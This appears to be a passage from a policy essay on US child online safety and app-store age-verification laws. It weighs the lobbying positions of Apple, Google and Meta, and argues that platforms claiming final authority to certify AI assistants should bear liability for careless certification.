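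Apple's main stated reason for opposing the stricter laws is privacy. In Insurance Journal's *Meta Clashes With Apple, Google Over Child Age Check Legislation* (2025), an Apple spokesperson promotes a feature that lets parents share a child's age range with apps without revealing sensitive information. Bloomberg Government's *Apple’s Cook Presses Congress Over Child Online Safety Bill* (2025) reports that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, lobbied Congress in December 2025 for a version of the legislation that would put the burden of protecting children on parents. Google says the responsibility should be shared. Its public policy director, Kareem Ghanem, told Axios (2025) that some of the bills were a "cynical attempt" by social media companies to leave everything to the app stores.

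Meta and the app-store companies each want the other to carry the duty. Meta backed Alabama's app-store law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a trade group for Apple and Google has sued to challenge it (Everett, 2026, *Apple and Google’s trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law*).

The privacy argument explains why Apple doesn't want to collect identity documents, but not why a family should be unable to sue if Apple mishandles a duty it does have. Google's argument for sharing responsibility also looks weaker beside its lobbying on chatbots. NPR reports that several state bills written with heavy input from the technology industry would exempt most of the popular chatbots. The campaign group Tech Oversight says in *Entering A New Era* that Google is reportedly involved in near-identical bills in at least six states that could shield companies from liability.

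According to the legal briefing *Utah Amends App Store Accountability Act (ASAA)*, Utah lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to enforce the law but kept parents' right to sue, and delayed key duties until May 2027. A technology trade association then dropped its lawsuit against the state. This doesn't necessarily mean the industry accepts private lawsuits, because with no state official left to enforce the law, its opponents may have had nobody to sue until a parent brought a case.

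In Europe, Apple and Google argue that a platform's operator must keep control of the device's safety, and Google wants the final say over which assistants get deeper access. Thayer (2025) uses the same kind of control to argue for liability, writing that app stores are best placed to check ages because the two companies already control every aspect of the app economy. This resembles the case for holding the least-cost avoider liable, but control over the store doesn't make it cheap to detect a dangerous conversation inside an app.

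A company can hold both positions consistently, because it can be good at stopping malware and bad at judging what suits a fourteen-year-old. The positions are harder to reconcile when the company wants sole authority over a decision. If Google wants to make the final decision on whether an assistant is safe enough to read a mailbox, it is in the best position to prevent harm from careless certification. It could compensate users for harm that a proper test would have prevented, and recover part of the money from the assistant's developer. Limiting its liability to careless certification would also give it less reason to reject a competitor's assistant that had passed the test.
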